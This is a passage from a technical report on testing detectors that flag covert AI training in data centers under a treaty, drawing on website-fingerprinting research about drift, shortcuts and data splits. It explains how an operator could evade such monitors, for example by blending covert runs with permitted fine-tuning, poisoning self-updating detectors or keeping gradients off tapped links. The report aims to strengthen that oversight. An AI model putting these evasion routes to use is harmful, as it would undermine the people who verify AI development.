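For the second person's visits, the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 14% to 46%, but the attacker lost half of the correct identifications. The remaining errors occur where an unmonitored page has nearly the same features as a monitored one and the classifier assigns high confidence to the wrong answer. Raising the threshold enough to remove these errors would also remove many correct matches.

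Wang took rejection much further with three kinds of check that can be added to an existing classifier. A confidence check scales the scores from 0 for the worst match to 1 for the best, then rejects the answer if the next-best matches score too high. In the most successful version, the next three matches had to average less than 0.08. A distance check rejects a trace that is unusually far from other traces of the page it supposedly matches, or closer to a different page. An ensemble check runs several classifiers and accepts an answer only if they all agree.

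The confidence check worked best on k-fingerprinting, an attack that combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees. At r = 1,000, the check raised precision from 2.4% to at least 86%, with no false positives on the 80,000 unmonitored pages. It raised CUMUL's precision only from 4.7% to 7.6%, perhaps because CUMUL's scores contain little information about how certain a match is. An ensemble of four classifiers reached at least 84.5%, but adding a fifth made it worse because the fifth rejected too many correct answers.

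Wang accepted low recall in exchange for precision, looking for the highest precision that kept recall above 20%. An attack could therefore qualify while missing almost four out of five monitored visits. Wang defends this choice by arguing that people return to the same sites, which gives the attacker more chances, and that even a 10% risk of exposure may deter a whistleblower. An inspector watching a training run for months might accept a similar trade-off, provided that the missed windows are spread across all covert runs and not concentrated in one kind.

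### What happens when the background gets harder

Wang's 80,000 unmonitored pages came from a ranking of popular sites, as did those of Juarez and colleagues. Panchenko and colleagues had already objected that distinguishing popular home pages from one another is an unrealistic test, because most page visits are to articles, profiles and other inner pages. They collected a different background set of almost 119,000 pages from links on Twitter, search results, random links on popular sites and a list of sites blocked in China. They then chose 1,125 other pages from the same sources to monitor and found that the attacker's best strategy was to train a separate classifier for each one.

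Performance fell steadily as they enlarged the background:

| Share of monitored pages with | 1,000 background pages | About 112,000 background pages |
|---|---|---|
| Precision above 80% | over 80% | 40% |
| Recall above 50% | almost all | under 50% |
| Recall above 90% | 60% | under 5% |

Precision fell partly because r rose from 25 to about 2,800 as the background grew, with 40 traces for each monitored page and one for each background page. Recall doesn't depend on r, so it must have fallen for another reason. A larger background probably contains more pages that resemble the monitored one, and a classifier that learns to reject them will also reject some real visits to the monitored page.

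Even these figures overstate the attacker's accuracy, because the researchers had removed all other pages on the monitored page's website from the background. An attacker trying to detect one Facebook profile, for example, would never have to distinguish it from other profiles. When the researchers put such pages back, both precision and recall fell further.

The attacker had also trained on 90% of the background, which nobody could do with the whole web. In a separate experiment, the researchers limited training to 5,000 background pages and counted how many other background pages each classifier mistook for its target. With a background of 20,000 pages, 20 of the 1,000 monitored pages had no false matches, but with 100,000, every monitored page had at least eight.

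Closed-world tests can give the wrong order of difficulty for two tasks. Among 20 websites, Panchenko and colleagues identified home pages with 99% accuracy, but identified sites from an assortment of their inner pages with only 82% accuracy. Recognizing whole websites therefore looked harder than recognizing single pages. It was easier against the large background, where precision for websites leveled off at a high value as the background grew, while precision for single pages kept falling.

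### Lawful workloads that resemble covert training

In a data center, the counterpart of another page on the same website is lawful work that communicates much as a covert training run does. An open-world test of a training detector should contain at least these activities:

| Lawful work | Possible resemblance to covert training |
|---|---|
| Declared training | Exchanges gradients in exactly the same way |
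| Permitted fine-tuning | Exchanges gradients, usually for a shorter time |
| Reinforcement learning | Alternates between inference and gradient exchange |
| Large-model inference | Passes intermediate results between servers all the time |
| Model loading | Sends a burst as large as the model |
| Checkpointing (saving a job's state to storage) | Sends large bursts at regular intervals |
| Scientific computing | Exchanges results after each step of a simulation |

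Declared training is the extreme case because a covert run would produce traffic with the same rhythm. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes the traffic of chips that work in lockstep. If one chip falls behind, all the others wait, so their links are either sending at full speed or idle. The inspector therefore has to tell declared and covert training apart by other means, such as checking whether the number of servers and the dates match a declaration.

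Fine-tuning is almost as difficult. The "violating" runs in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype were fine-tuning jobs that stood in for large-scale pretraining. This substitution is reasonable because both exchange gradients, but for the same reason a detector built on such traces would flag fine-tuning that a treaty allows.

Inference resembles training more closely as models grow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their text model on a single server, but operators of larger systems often use one group of chips to read a prompt and another to write the answer. The first group has to send the second its KV cache, which stores intermediate results about the prompt. *MoSE* (2026) models a cluster that handles both training and inference, and in its inference-heavy scenario KV caches account for 70% of the traffic between groups. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that traffic within a server or a pod can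 distinguish training from inference.

Loading a model or saving a checkpoint can produce bursts as large as those from training. Stored at two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-R1's weights are the same size as one of its full gradients. Loading the model pushed lawful inference above Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed limit of one megabyte per second. Checkpoints also recur on a schedule, like training bursts, but both checkpoint and loading traffic flow mainly in one direction.

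An inspector could flag whatever differs from the declared work instead of identifying each workload. This would avoid a closed-world classifier's error of labelling an unfamiliar workload as a familiar one, but it could raise false alarms about unfamiliar work that is harmless. Kimpson's power-supply monitor, which had recordings of declared inference and idling, flagged every window of undeclared work running alongside the inference, but also every window of openly run training and of non-AI computing.

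Raising the alarm threshold is a poor way to prevent such false alarms. Kimpson tried it on the version of the monitor that had learned only text generation and therefore flagged idling. Idle periods were added to the data that set the threshold, but not to the monitor's model of normal operation. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all of the hidden work, whereas the version that had learned idling as part of normal operation caught all of it. Lawful activity that resembles hidden work should therefore be included in the data from which a detector learns, as well as in the test.

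### How omissions raise the score

The next table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a test leaves out the difficult cases. One detector with 98% recall goes through six tests, each adding another kind of lawful work to those in the tests above it. The table excludes declared training because the inspector would check it against the declaration.

| Lawful work added | Traces added | False alarms added | False-positive rate of the whole test | Precision at r = 100 |
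|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference on one server | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% | 95% |
| Inference across servers | 2,000 | 10 | 0.16% | 86% |
| Model loading and checkpointing | 1,200 | 17 | 0.33% | 75% |
| Scientific computing | 400 | 40 | 0.73% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 | 60 | 1.3% | 42% |
| Permitted fine-tuning | 200 | 180 | 3.1% | 24% |

The same detector's precision falls from 95% to 24%. Fine-tuning causes 58% of the false alarms, though it makes up only 2% of the lawful traces. A tester who collected only inference traces could make the test ten times larger and still report 95% precision.

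The false-positive rate also depends on how common each kind of lawful work is. If fine-tuning made up 10% of lawful traces instead of 2%, the false-positive rate would rise to about 10% and precision would fall to 9%. Nobody knows the proportions for a foreign data center, and an operator could change them. Testers should therefore publish a separate false-positive rate for each kind of work, so that an inspector can recalculate the overall rate for a particular facility. They should also leave some kinds of work out of the detector's training data. A detector that has learned to reject one weather simulation will probably reject another, but that is little evidence of how it would classify a kind of computation it wasn't trained on.

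Recordings from working clusters would make the most realistic background, but they are hard to label. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster that one organization used to develop language models, the network counters combined the traffic of every job on the same switches, so a second job on six servers inflated the readings during one job's peak. The telemetry also recorded only one value every 60 seconds, which smooths out the bursts of less than a second that a training detector might look for. To build a usable benchmark, testers would need more frequent measurements and the operator's records of which job ran where.

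## Experiments that change one laboratory condition at a time

A benchmark could contain every kind of lawful work and still come from a single cluster, with one software version and one type of chip. A detector that did well on it might fail on another cluster. Website fingerprinters have the same problem because they train on their own browsers and connections. Juarez and colleagues measured the size of this problem in their 2014 study by changing one setting at a time.

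### A control crawl and a test crawl

Juarez and colleagues loaded the home pages of the 100 most popular sites many times with every setting at its usual value (the control crawl), then loaded the same pages with one setting changed (the test crawl). They trained a classifier on 36 control traces per page and tested it on other traces from the control crawl, which gave a baseline, and on traces from the test crawl. If only the chosen setting differs between the crawls, the gap between the two scores shows how much the mismatch between training and test data hurts the classifier. They could not control Tor's random choice of relays or day-to-day changes in the pages. To limit the effect of page changes, they aimed to use crawls no more than five days apart.

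| Condition | Training data | Test data | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabs | One page at a time | Second page opened 0.5 seconds later | 77% | 9.8% |
| Tabs | One page at a time | Second page opened 5 seconds later | 77% | 8.2% |
| Browser version | 3.5 | 3.5.2.1 | 76% | 72% |
| Browser version | 3.5.2.1 | 2.4.7 | 80% | 6.5% |
| Network | Leuven | New York | 67% | 8.8% |
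| Network | Singapore | New York | 76% | 69% |

The scoring in the tab experiment was lenient, since a guess counted as correct if it matched either of the two pages. Accuracy halved when the classifier had to identify the page in the foreground. A longer delay between loading the two pages didn't improve accuracy, even though a five-second delay left about 30% of the trace free of overlap.

Singapore is much farther from New York than Leuven is, so distance can't explain the network results. The machine in Leuven was on a university network, while those in New York and Singapore were in data centers owned by the same company. Juarez and colleagues suggest that the two data center connections had similar properties because data centers tend to be closer to the internet's main lines. If so, an inspector might get usable training data from a reference cluster on another continent, provided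 its equipment resembles the operator's. The evidence comes from only one favorable pair of locations, though, and researchers examined the question again in 2026 using genuine Tor traffic.

Other changes probably explain much of the drop to 6.5% accuracy between browser versions. In the study's list of crawls, the crawl that matches the 80% baseline took place in New York on March 25. The only crawl of version 2.4.7 that matches the baseline for that version took place in Leuven on February 3. The two crawls therefore seem to have been seven weeks apart and to differ in both browser and network. In the network experiment, moving between the same two cities cut accuracy to 8.8%, even though the browser appears to have been nearly the same. Anyone who compares two data centers will have similar trouble isolating a cause, because data centers rarely differ in only one respect.

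### Lost information or the wrong training data

A changed condition can lower accuracy because the training data no longer match the traffic or because the traffic carries less information. Training on new recordings would fix only the first problem. The baselines suggest that mismatched training data caused the drops for browser versions and networks. When the training and test data came from the same browser version, the classifier identified the right page in 63–80% of cases, depending on the version, so the traffic still contained the pages' patterns. Juarez and colleagues never trained a classifier on pages loaded in two tabs, so their experiment doesn't show how much information remained when the tabs' traffic overlapped.

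Miller, Huang and colleagues measured both effects in *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* (2014). They tried to identify individual pages within ten health, finance, legal and video sites from encrypted traffic without Tor, where an observer can usually see which site someone visits. They used virtual machines to record 463,125 page loads in four modes, which differed in whether the browser used a cache, whether it kept cookies between sessions, and whether it visited one site or all ten.

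A cache stores files from earlier visits so that the browser doesn't have to download them again. Turning it on for both the training and the test data lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, probably because loading cached pages produces less traffic, which reveals less. Differences between the training and test data mattered for cookies, the small files a site uses to recognize a returning browser. Classifiers generally did 5–10 points better when both sets of data shared the same cookies. When caching, separate cookies and more varied browsing were combined, the accuracy of the worst-affected attack fell from 68% to 51%.

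### Separating pages and removing noise

*On Realistically Attacking Tor with Website Fingerprinting* (Wang and Goldberg, 2016) tried to recover the accuracy that classifiers lose on mixed traffic. Its classifier had a recall of only 15% on the joined traces of two random pages when they were not separated first.

Most pages turned out to be easy to separate. Wang and Goldberg cut the recording wherever traffic paused for more than a second, and recall on single pages was 88%, compared with 89% without any cutting. The attacker had to cut the training traces by the same rule, or recall dropped to 81%. Earlier research put the average time on a page at about a minute, so a pause of a second between pages should be common. For shorter gaps, a second classifier looked for the point where a new page began:

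| Situation | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| One page, which should stay whole | 97% |
| Two pages with a pause of less than a second | 88% |
| Second page interrupts the first | 63% |
| Both pages load at the same time | 32% |

Wang and Goldberg counted a cut as correct if it fell within 25 Tor cells of the right place. They did not try to separate three or more pages that ran together.

Background traffic was harder to handle. Recall fell markedly once other activity added about 20 cells (80 kilobits) per second, a rate that music, video and downloads can all exceed. Wang and Goldberg first tried to delete this noise. For a file download, their method removed 55% of the noise cells but also 39% of the page's cells, and the classifier did little better than guessing on what remained. The noise was too irregular to subtract because the gaps between its cells varied by several times their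 average length.

Wang and Goldberg had more success by adding noise to the training data. The attacker copies background packets from the target's own traffic into the training traces, without needing to know what produced them. With music playing, this gave 69% recall and a 2.6% false-positive rate. During a download, it gave 48% recall and a 3.3% false-positive rate. In 2014 the same classifier had reached 85% recall and a 0.6% false-positive rate on clean traces. If users visited 100 unmonitored pages for every monitored one, precision would fall from roughly 59% on clean traces to 21% with music. Wang and Goldberg tested each repair separately and acknowledge that they don't know how accurate a complete attack would be on real users.

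On a data-center link, another job is the equivalent of a second browser tab. Splitting the traffic at pauses would help less than it does with tabs, since two jobs may run side by side for weeks. Adding the background traffic to the classifier's training data looks more promising if the inspector can record the other job alone, for example before the suspicious traffic begins.

### Learning the recording instead of the activity

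In all these experiments, researchers deliberately made the test data differ from the training data. A test can also give misleading results when the two have too much in common. If both contain the same artifact of the recording process, a classifier can score well by recognizing that artifact, which researchers call a shortcut. Data leakage occurs when training uses information from the test data or other information that would be unavailable in practice.

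*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* describes a malware detector trained on harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. Recall was 96%, but only 85% when both kinds of app came from Google's store. Accuracy fell much less, from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app had been the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned a shortcut, which was to tell the stores apart. The paper also reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of them at least in part, and training on information that would be unavailable in practice affected 73%. Every paper had at least three of the errors.

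An inspector could easily repeat the mistake made with the app stores. If all the examples of training came from the inspector's own test cluster and all the examples of serving came from a commercial one, a detector could reach a high score by telling the two clusters apart.

Network traffic offers classifiers many shortcuts. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe one in the counters in packet headers. When two computers open a connection, each picks a random starting number and raises it as it sends data. The number grows slowly, so its leading digits stay much the same throughout the connection. If a researcher splits packets from one connection between the training and test data, a classifier that reads headers can match them by these digits, which have nothing to do with the activity. Timestamps and packet identification numbers create the same risk.

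Some shortcuts have no dedicated field. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) lists the order of data collection, the network configuration, the state of the operating system and background traffic. Automated browsing may provide another. Juarez and colleagues controlled their browsers with a program that waited five seconds after each page loaded, on machines with operating-system updates turned off. They loaded even the pages from real people's browsing logs this way. A classifier that relied on such regular behavior would not have lost accuracy in their tests, but it might do worse on traffic from a person who scrolls and clicks.

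### The same model under different splits

In 2025 and 2026, several teams re-examined classifiers that identify apps, websites or malware in encrypted traffic. They mostly kept the models and changed how they split the data between training and testing. In the table, the usual split assigns packets or connections at random, and the stricter split keeps related ones in the same set.

| Study | Data | Kept on one side of the split | Usual split | Stricter split |
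|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 120 websites | All packets of a connection | up to 98% | about 40% at best |
| Yu and colleagues | VPN traffic | All connections started by one computer | 78% | 23% |
| Yu and colleagues | Malware and ordinary apps | All connections started by one computer | 99% | 75% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Apps on a 5G network | All traffic in one recording | 99% | 57% |
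| Sharma and colleagues | A national network | All traffic from one day | 78% | 78% |
| Sharma and colleagues | A national network | All traffic to one server | 78% | 59% |

The first row gives accuracy, and its 98% is the highest that earlier papers had claimed for such models. The other rows give macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class and then averages those scores.

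Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, examined large models pretrained on unlabelled traffic. Once the shortcuts were removed, a simple classifier matched or beat the best of them. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, also varied how many source addresses the training and test data shared. Accuracy was 32–33 points higher when they shared all addresses than when they shared none, but only about 8 points higher when the identifying fields were hidden.

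Hiding the addresses doesn't solve the problem. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, gave their model only packet sizes, directions and times, plus summary figures calculated from them. Its score still fell from 99% to 57% when they held out whole recordings. An inspector's detector would have much the same inputs. Each of the 5G recordings contained a single app, so a model could identify the app by recognizing the recording from its traffic. But part of the drop occurred because some apps had only one or two recordings, so the stricter split could remove an app from training altogether. In one division of the data, the model had to classify the game platform Roblox as a "metaverse" service after training on only one other app of that kind.

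On the national network, holding out whole days, later dates or the users' computers made no measurable difference, while holding out servers lowered the score by 19 points. Which split is strict enough therefore depends on how the data was produced. Sharma and colleagues propose a quick check before training the real model: give a very simple classifier a single identifier, such as the recording's name, and see how well it predicts the labels. On the 5G data, a classifier given only the recording's name scored 98% under a random split and zero when whole recordings were held out.

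Removing a suspected shortcut from the test data alone is a poor check, because it also creates a mismatch with the training data. When Yu and colleagues blanked the internet addresses in only the malware test data, the YaTC model's score fell from 99% to 88%. When they blanked the addresses in the training data as well, it returned to 99%. On website traffic, another model, ET-BERT, fell from 82% to 4% in the first test and recovered only to 35% in the second. It had either depended on the addresses or been unable to adapt to their absence.

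Wickramasinghe and colleagues retrained both models each time they hid part of the traffic data. On website traffic that used a current encryption standard, hiding addresses and port numbers lowered ET-BERT's average accuracy from 96% to 51% and YaTC's from 90% to 62%. YaTC's full recovery on the malware data may be weak evidence of how it handles encrypted traffic, because the researchers found that 94.7% of the sessions in that collection weren't encrypted. In *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), removing strong identifiers reduced accuracy on all six datasets, but hiding some other shortcut fields made the models more accurate.

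### Matching conditions in a data center

Each condition that web researchers varied has a rough counterpart in detecting AI training. The last column covers Sarbakysh and Moskvin's network prototype and Kimpson's power-supply monitor.

| Condition in web tests | Effect on web classifiers | Data-center counterpart | Tested on AI workloads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second tab or a download | Accuracy from 77% to 8–10% with a second tab | Mix of jobs on one link | Partly, by Kimpson on one chip |
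| Browser version | From 80% to 6.5%, with other changes | Version of the training or serving software | Apparently not |
| Network location | From 67% to 9%, or from 76% to 69% | Cluster layout | No, the network prototype had only two servers |
| A computer absent from training | Macro-F1 from 78% to 23%, or from 99% to 75% | Chip generation | Apparently not |
| Page boundary misplaced by up to 25 cells | Recall about 20 points lower, or worse if the start is missing | Share of links tapped | Apparently not |
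| Browser cache | Up to 10 points lower | Model files already stored on the servers | Apparently not |

Kimpson's test of mixed jobs measured the electrical current of only one chip. A shared network link carries the combined traffic of many servers, so a small covert job could go unnoticed among large lawful ones.

Software may matter more than the table suggests, because operators update it often. A new version of the library that exchanges gradients could split them differently or start sending them earlier in each step, even if the training stayed the same. Newer chips would probably shorten the steps too, and a detector that looks for a burst every ten seconds might miss bursts that come every four. Total volume is likely to be a more reliable signal than exact timing, since every copy of the model must still receive the others' updates. Volume would be less reliable if the inspector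 tapped only some of the links, because the operator's software controls which links carry the gradients.

An inspector with a small reference cluster could run the control-and-test experiment by recording the same fine-tuning job under two versions of the library, with the chips, cables and model unchanged. The inspector would then train a classifier on recordings from the first version and test it on recordings from the second. If the score dropped, training and testing a classifier on the second version alone would show whether the pattern had vanished or only changed. The inspector would also need to change several conditions together, because a foreign data center is likely to differ from the reference cluster in most of them at once. Juarez and colleagues did not look closely at such combinations.

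### How to split the data

A long training run yields thousands of five-minute windows. If a tester assigned them at random, the detector would meet almost every test run during training and could pass by recognizing it. All windows from one run therefore belong on the same side, and the larger groups to which runs belong need the same treatment:

| Held out as a whole | What a lower score would suggest |
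|---|---|
| Runs | The detector recognizes individual runs |
| Sites | It relies on one building's layout or background traffic |
| Operators | It relies on one company's software or working habits |
| Hardware generations | It relies on the speed and timing of particular chips |

For each kind of group, the tester trains on all members but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this for every member. The tester should report the individual scores alongside the average. A detector that works for four operators and fails for a fifth can still have a tolerable-looking average recall, even though the fifth may be the operator that cheats.

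Every site also has to contribute both training and lawful work other than training. Otherwise, the site's name reveals the label, as the recording's name did in the 5G data. Sharma and colleagues' single-identifier check would detect this problem for sites, servers and dates. If one operator owns all the newest chips, holding out that operator changes both the company and the hardware, so only an experiment on the reference cluster can separate the two effects.

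The held-out data must not influence any earlier choice, including the alarm threshold. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* reports that researchers often calculate feature weights from the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaks information about the test data into training. The same risk applies to the method in *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which finds shortcuts by comparing a model's behavior on its training data and on a second dataset from a different setting. Removing the features that would not be valid in use made the classifiers up to three times better in new settings. But because the second dataset helped to choose the features, the final test needs a third dataset.

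A detector that fails at a new site may need only a few local examples to recover. When Sharma and colleagues moved their model from one dataset to the other, five labelled connections per class recovered 91% of the lost performance. An operator could supply such examples of declared training and serving, but would be unlikely to supply them for a covert run. Testers should therefore report scores both with and without local examples.

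The number of groups also limits what a test can establish. If a detector works at all ten held-out sites, it could still fail at about a quarter of all sites, even if the ten were a random sample. That figure is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate (0.74¹⁰ is about 5%), and recording more windows at the same ten sites would not lower it.

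## Experiments that test a classifier weeks or months later

A detector that works at every site this year may fail at the same sites next year because the traffic has changed. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. It can happen when the traffic of a known class changes. When Juarez and colleagues loaded Google's German home page 40 times around Valentine's Day, the traces fell into two groups of clearly different sizes, because the page showed a special drawing on only some visits.

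New classes can also appear. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors for the web addresses that some malware generates automatically. Its data covered 58 malware families in 2017 and 65 by 2019. The mix of classes can also shift. If operators did more fine-tuning, for example, a detector could raise more false alarms even though each kind of job produced the same traffic as before. Website fingerprinting studies have mostly measured changes in known classes, because they return to a fixed list of sites.

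### How fast accuracy falls

Juarez and colleagues trained their classifier on 36 traces of each home page and tested it on recordings from the next 90 days. Its accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days, and other classifiers showed similar drops.

Later classifiers stayed accurate for longer. In *Automated Website Fingerprinting through Deep Learning* (2017), Rimmer and colleagues trained three neural networks on 2,000 traces of each of 200 sites. After eight weeks, each network still identified at least 66% of visits. The network that was most accurate at the start lost 29 percentage points of accuracy, while one that read only the first 150 Tor cells of each trace lost 17. The older CUMUL attack lost 31.

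Two studies each followed about 100 sites for longer. *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Tor traffic from March to December 2024, and *ResAware* (2026) used web traffic from November 2025 to April 2026. Both tested Deep Fingerprinting and a newer network, Robust Fingerprinting. The table gives F1 scores in percent, by days since training.

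| Classifier and data | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting, 2024 | 82 | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Deep Fingerprinting, 2024 | 66 | 55 | 49 | 44 |
| Robust Fingerprinting, 2025–26 | 90 | 40 | 37 | – |
| Deep Fingerprinting, 2025–26 | 91 | 74 | 61 | – |

The studies differ on which classifier stays accurate longer, probably because of packet timing. Robust Fingerprinting counts the packets in fixed time slots, so a slower connection pushes packets into later slots. Deep Fingerprinting uses only the order of incoming and outgoing packets. When Deng, Zhang and colleagues trained both on traffic from Singapore and tested them on traffic from Britain, Robust Fingerprinting fell from 89% to 17%, and Deep Fingerprinting from 76% to 50%.

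In *ResAware*, most of Robust Fingerprinting's decline came between days 30 and 60, when it fell from 90% to 46%. Another classifier that counts packets in time slots fell from 88% to 35% in the same month, but Deep Fingerprinting fell only from 91% to 87%. A hundred websites are unlikely to have been redesigned in one month, so a change in the network or the recording setup seems a better explanation than new content. The files on the pages were also fairly stable. A comparison classifier that used the type, size and order of each page's files, which an eavesdropper can't see, fell only from 96% to 89% between days 30 and 150.

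The amount of training data also affects how quickly accuracy falls. Rimmer and colleagues found that CUMUL performed much better on later traffic when it was trained on more traces per site. If a classifier is trained on only 36 traces from a short period, they may all come from one version of a page, and the classifier may learn that version's temporary details.

*Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) followed 102 sites for 16 months and kept only those that stayed accessible throughout. This selection probably makes drift look slower than it would for an arbitrary list of sites. The eleven attacks it tested still averaged only 37–69% accuracy on later recordings.

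An aging classifier can fail unnoticed because many of its new errors are missed detections. Shadbeh and colleagues saw mainly this kind of decline over six months, and in *DRIFT* the share of malicious addresses the classifier missed rose sharply as the gap between training and testing grew. In an open-world test in *ResAware* that held the false-positive rate at 1%, Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell from 51% on day 30 to 20% on day 150. With 100 unmonitored traces per monitored one, that would cut precision from about 34% to 17%. An inspector using such a detector would receive slightly fewer alarms and might mistake the drop for good news.

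### How random splits let a model train on the future

Many tests can't reveal drift because they mix old and new data. Suppose a researcher records traffic from a website every day for a year, then randomly assigns the traces to training and testing. If the site changes its design in July, both sets will contain the new design. The classifier will recognize a test trace from July partly because it was trained on traces from August, which an attacker who trained a classifier in June would not have had.

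Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on two detectors of malicious Android apps. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and changed only which dates went into training and testing:

| Training and test data | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Later apps for training, earlier ones for testing | 0.76 | 0.49 |
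| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split will usually put some members of each family into the training data. But in real use, some malware comes from families that didn't exist when the detector was trained. The result in the third row is inflated for another reason. If the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, a detector can succeed by telling old apps from new ones.

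Pendlebury and colleagues therefore propose three rules. All training examples must predate all test examples, the malware and benign software in each test period must come from the same dates, and the test data must contain a realistic share of malware. For a treaty detector, the second rule would forbid a test in which all the lawful traffic came from one year and all the covert training traffic from the next.

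To compare detectors over time, they also propose a score called area under time (AUT). If f₁ to f_N are a detector's scores in N equally spaced periods,

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Applied to the five monthly F1 scores in *ResAware*, the formula gives 0.76 for Deep Fingerprinting and 0.46 for Robust Fingerprinting, although their scores on day 30 were less than one point apart. An average can still flatter an old detector. Deep Fingerprinting's score on day 150 was only 0.61, and an inspector who used it on that day would have to rely on the lower number.

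Sharma and colleagues found on their national network that testing in time order doesn't always lower the score, but a tester can only learn whether it will by trying it.

### Ways to keep a classifier current

The simplest remedy is to collect new labelled traces and train again. Juarez and colleagues estimate that collection takes n × m × i recordings, for n pages that each have m distinct versions, with i recordings of each version. If pages change every d days, the daily work is the work of one full update divided by d. They suspected that this could be too much even for a well-funded attacker. Retraining may not make performance steady either. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained malware detectors did not always perform consistently over time.

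A less demanding method is to adjust an existing classifier with a few new examples. *Beyond a Single Perspective* trained classifiers on the first day's traffic and later gave them ten new labelled traces per site. Robust Fingerprinting reached 81% accuracy on day 270 and 70% on day 480, while Deep Fingerprinting reached 59% and 43%. NetCLR, an attack designed to adapt from few examples, reached only 22–23%.

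Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCSM*, improved accuracy without using more labelled examples by first training a network on unlabelled traffic. They tested it on 200 sites in recordings of real Tor users, counting an answer as correct if the site was among the network's top three guesses. With ten labelled traces per site from the current week, accuracy stayed between 77% and 82% for six weeks. Without new labels after the first of those weeks, it fell from 80% to 68%. Keeping the network up to date required 2,000 labelled traces a week, even though it had already learned from seven weeks of traffic.

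Deng, Zhang and colleagues avoid new labels altogether. Their method, Proteus, keeps adjusting a classifier on the unlabelled traffic it is observing:

1. It changes the classifier so that its internal representations of old and new traffic have similar distributions.
2. It pushes the classifier towards confident answers on the new traffic.
3. It selects the answers most likely to be correct and trains on them as if they were true labels.

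After 270 days, the updated classifier had an F1 score of 82%, compared with 60% without updates. The method works because most new traces of a site are still more similar to its old traces than to traces of other sites. If a class changed so much that it looked like a different one, the third step could train the classifier on its own mistakes.

A classifier can also reject unfamiliar traces instead of classifying them, as in the Classify-Verify step that Juarez and colleagues tested. Rejecting them would not restore the lost recall, because a rejected trace of covert training is still missed. But counting rejections requires no labels, so a sudden increase can serve as a warning, though an unreliable one, that the traffic has changed.

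### Changes during a treaty

The longest of these website studies covered 16 months, but a treaty might last many years. Data centers also change in ways that websites do not. An operator can update the library that exchanges gradients on every server in one night, which may change the traffic pattern of every training run at once.

Research on Tor suggests that software updates can matter more than months of gradual change. Deng, Zhang and colleagues measured drift by energy distance, which compares the differences between old and new traces with the differences within each group:

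D = 2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

Here x and x′ are old traces, y and y′ are new ones, and E is the average over pairs. After 150 days, four-fifths of the websites had moved by less than 4.7. Changing Tor from version 0.4.7 to 0.4.8 moved the average website by 4.7, and changing it from 0.4.5 to 0.4.8 moved it by 8.8. Deng, Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast. Even with ten new examples per site, their network identified 97% of visits after three months of ordinary drift, but only 70% after a switch from Tor Browser to Chrome.

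New hardware could remove the pattern from the inspector's view. A covert run might occupy ten racks, with the inspector's taps on the links between them. If the next generation of racks holds ten times as many chips, the same run could fit inside one rack, and its gradients would never cross a tapped link. The inspector would have to move the taps, because retraining the detector would not help.

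Training methods that communicate less often would make the pattern rarer. In the earlier example based on DeepSeek-R1, the groups of chips exchanged gradients every ten seconds, so a five-minute window contained about 30 exchanges. If the groups synchronized once every 100 steps, as DiLoCo-style training might allow, the exchanges would come almost 17 minutes apart. If each exchange were brief, about 70% of five-minute windows would contain none. A detector that looks for regular bursts within five minutes would need a much longer window and probably new training data.

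### Who supplies the new examples

To retrain a detector, an inspector would need recordings of current workloads on current hardware, and the operator under inspection has the most of those workloads and that hardware.

The inspector could instead record examples on a reference cluster, but this could take a lot of time. Suppose there are seven kinds of workload, five software versions in use and 30 two-hour recordings of each combination. By the formula of Juarez and colleagues, one update needs 1,050 recordings, or 2,100 hours on the cluster. If the traffic changes every 60 days, that comes to 35 hours of recording a day, so even two clusters would be busy most of the time. (The numbers are invented, but the inspector could reduce them only by covering fewer workloads or versions, or by recording less of each.)

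The inspector's reference cluster might also differ from the operator's. Some website fingerprinting researchers have tried to get new labels from Tor's exit relays, where the destination is visible. Deng, Zhang and colleagues point out that traffic at the exit relays looks different from traffic near the user, where the attacker listens, and that classifiers trained on the first do poorly on the second. Labels from the reference cluster could have the same weakness if its links or taps were arranged differently from the operator's.

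The operator could supply the examples instead, but if it chose them itself, it could leave out the software settings it planned to use for a covert run. It would be safer for the inspector to choose jobs at random from the operator's declared work and watch the operator repeat them on tapped servers. To save effort, the inspector could concentrate on the traces that are hardest for the detector to classify, an approach known as active learning.

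A detector that updates without labels, as Proteus does, would not rely on the operator to label its traffic truthfully, but it would still learn from traffic the operator controls. If the operator introduced covert training slowly, alongside lawful work that resembled it, the detector might gradually learn to treat both as lawful. An inspector should therefore keep older versions of the detector and a set of trusted recordings, and check that each update still recognizes the recordings correctly.

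### Dates and expiry on a certificate of accuracy

If an independent body certified a detector's accuracy, the certificate would have to say when and for how long the figures applied. An invented example might read:

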